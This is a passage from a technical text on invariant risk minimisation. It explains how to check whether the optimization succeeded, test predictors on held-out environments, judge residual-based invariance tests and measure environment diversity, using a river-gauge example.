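It also helps to run the same code on simulated data of the same size with a known answer. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that small changes to the best regression can make the penalized version unstable, sometimes so unstable that it generalizes worse than ERM. One successful simulation is therefore weak evidence that the optimizer will work on another dataset.

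If the optimization succeeded, the next step is to repeat the regression in an environment held out from both training and tuning. In the earlier example with two spurious features, the best coefficient on the feature along p was the same in both training environments but changed sign in a third. Such a change means either that there were too few training environments or that no stable relation exists. Repeatedly adding the held-out environment to the training set, retraining, and testing on a new one distinguishes the two cases. If there were too few environments, the predictor eventually stops changing and is still useful. If no stable relation exists, the feasible predictors get worse with each added environment until little more than a constant is left.

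An analyst who has a list of suspected causes can also test them directly, but the usual tests don't match IRM's constraint. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) describes a common test, which fits a single regression to the pooled data and then compares the means and variances of its residuals across environments. In Example 1, this test gives the wrong answer for both variables. All the residual means are zero, but rainfall fails on the variances, as it did under ICP. The gauge's residual variances are 0.957 and 0.978, a difference that would take tens of thousands of observations per catchment to detect, so the gauge passes in most samples.

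For IRM, it is better to compare the mean residual at similar values of the prediction and ignore the variances. The regression must also be flexible enough. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) warns that if the true relation is strongly nonlinear and the test assumes a linear one, typically no set of features passes, which is also the result when the premise is false.

Zhou and colleagues suggest first measuring how diverse the environments are. They take the range of each feature's correlation with Y across environments, then the median of these ranges over features. A low value is a reason to collect more varied environments before blaming the algorithm. The river example shows that a high value doesn't guarantee that the environments are sufficient. When only the variance of rainfall changes, the measure is 0.059, about ten times its value in the original Example 1 (0.006).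 Yet only the original pair of environments exposes the gauge, because most of the change in the other pair is in rainfall's own correlation with the river.

The premise can also fail in a less harmful way, when both the causal relation and the spurious features are stable. ERM then has a lower error than the invariant predictor in each held-out environment, as in most of Nastl and Hardt's comparisons. In that case ERM is the better choice unless there is a specific reason to expect a larger shift later.

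These checks need at least three environments. With two, holding one out leaves a single training environment, where IRM is the same as ERM. An analyst with only two has to find a third or judge from knowledge of the system whether the causes are stable.
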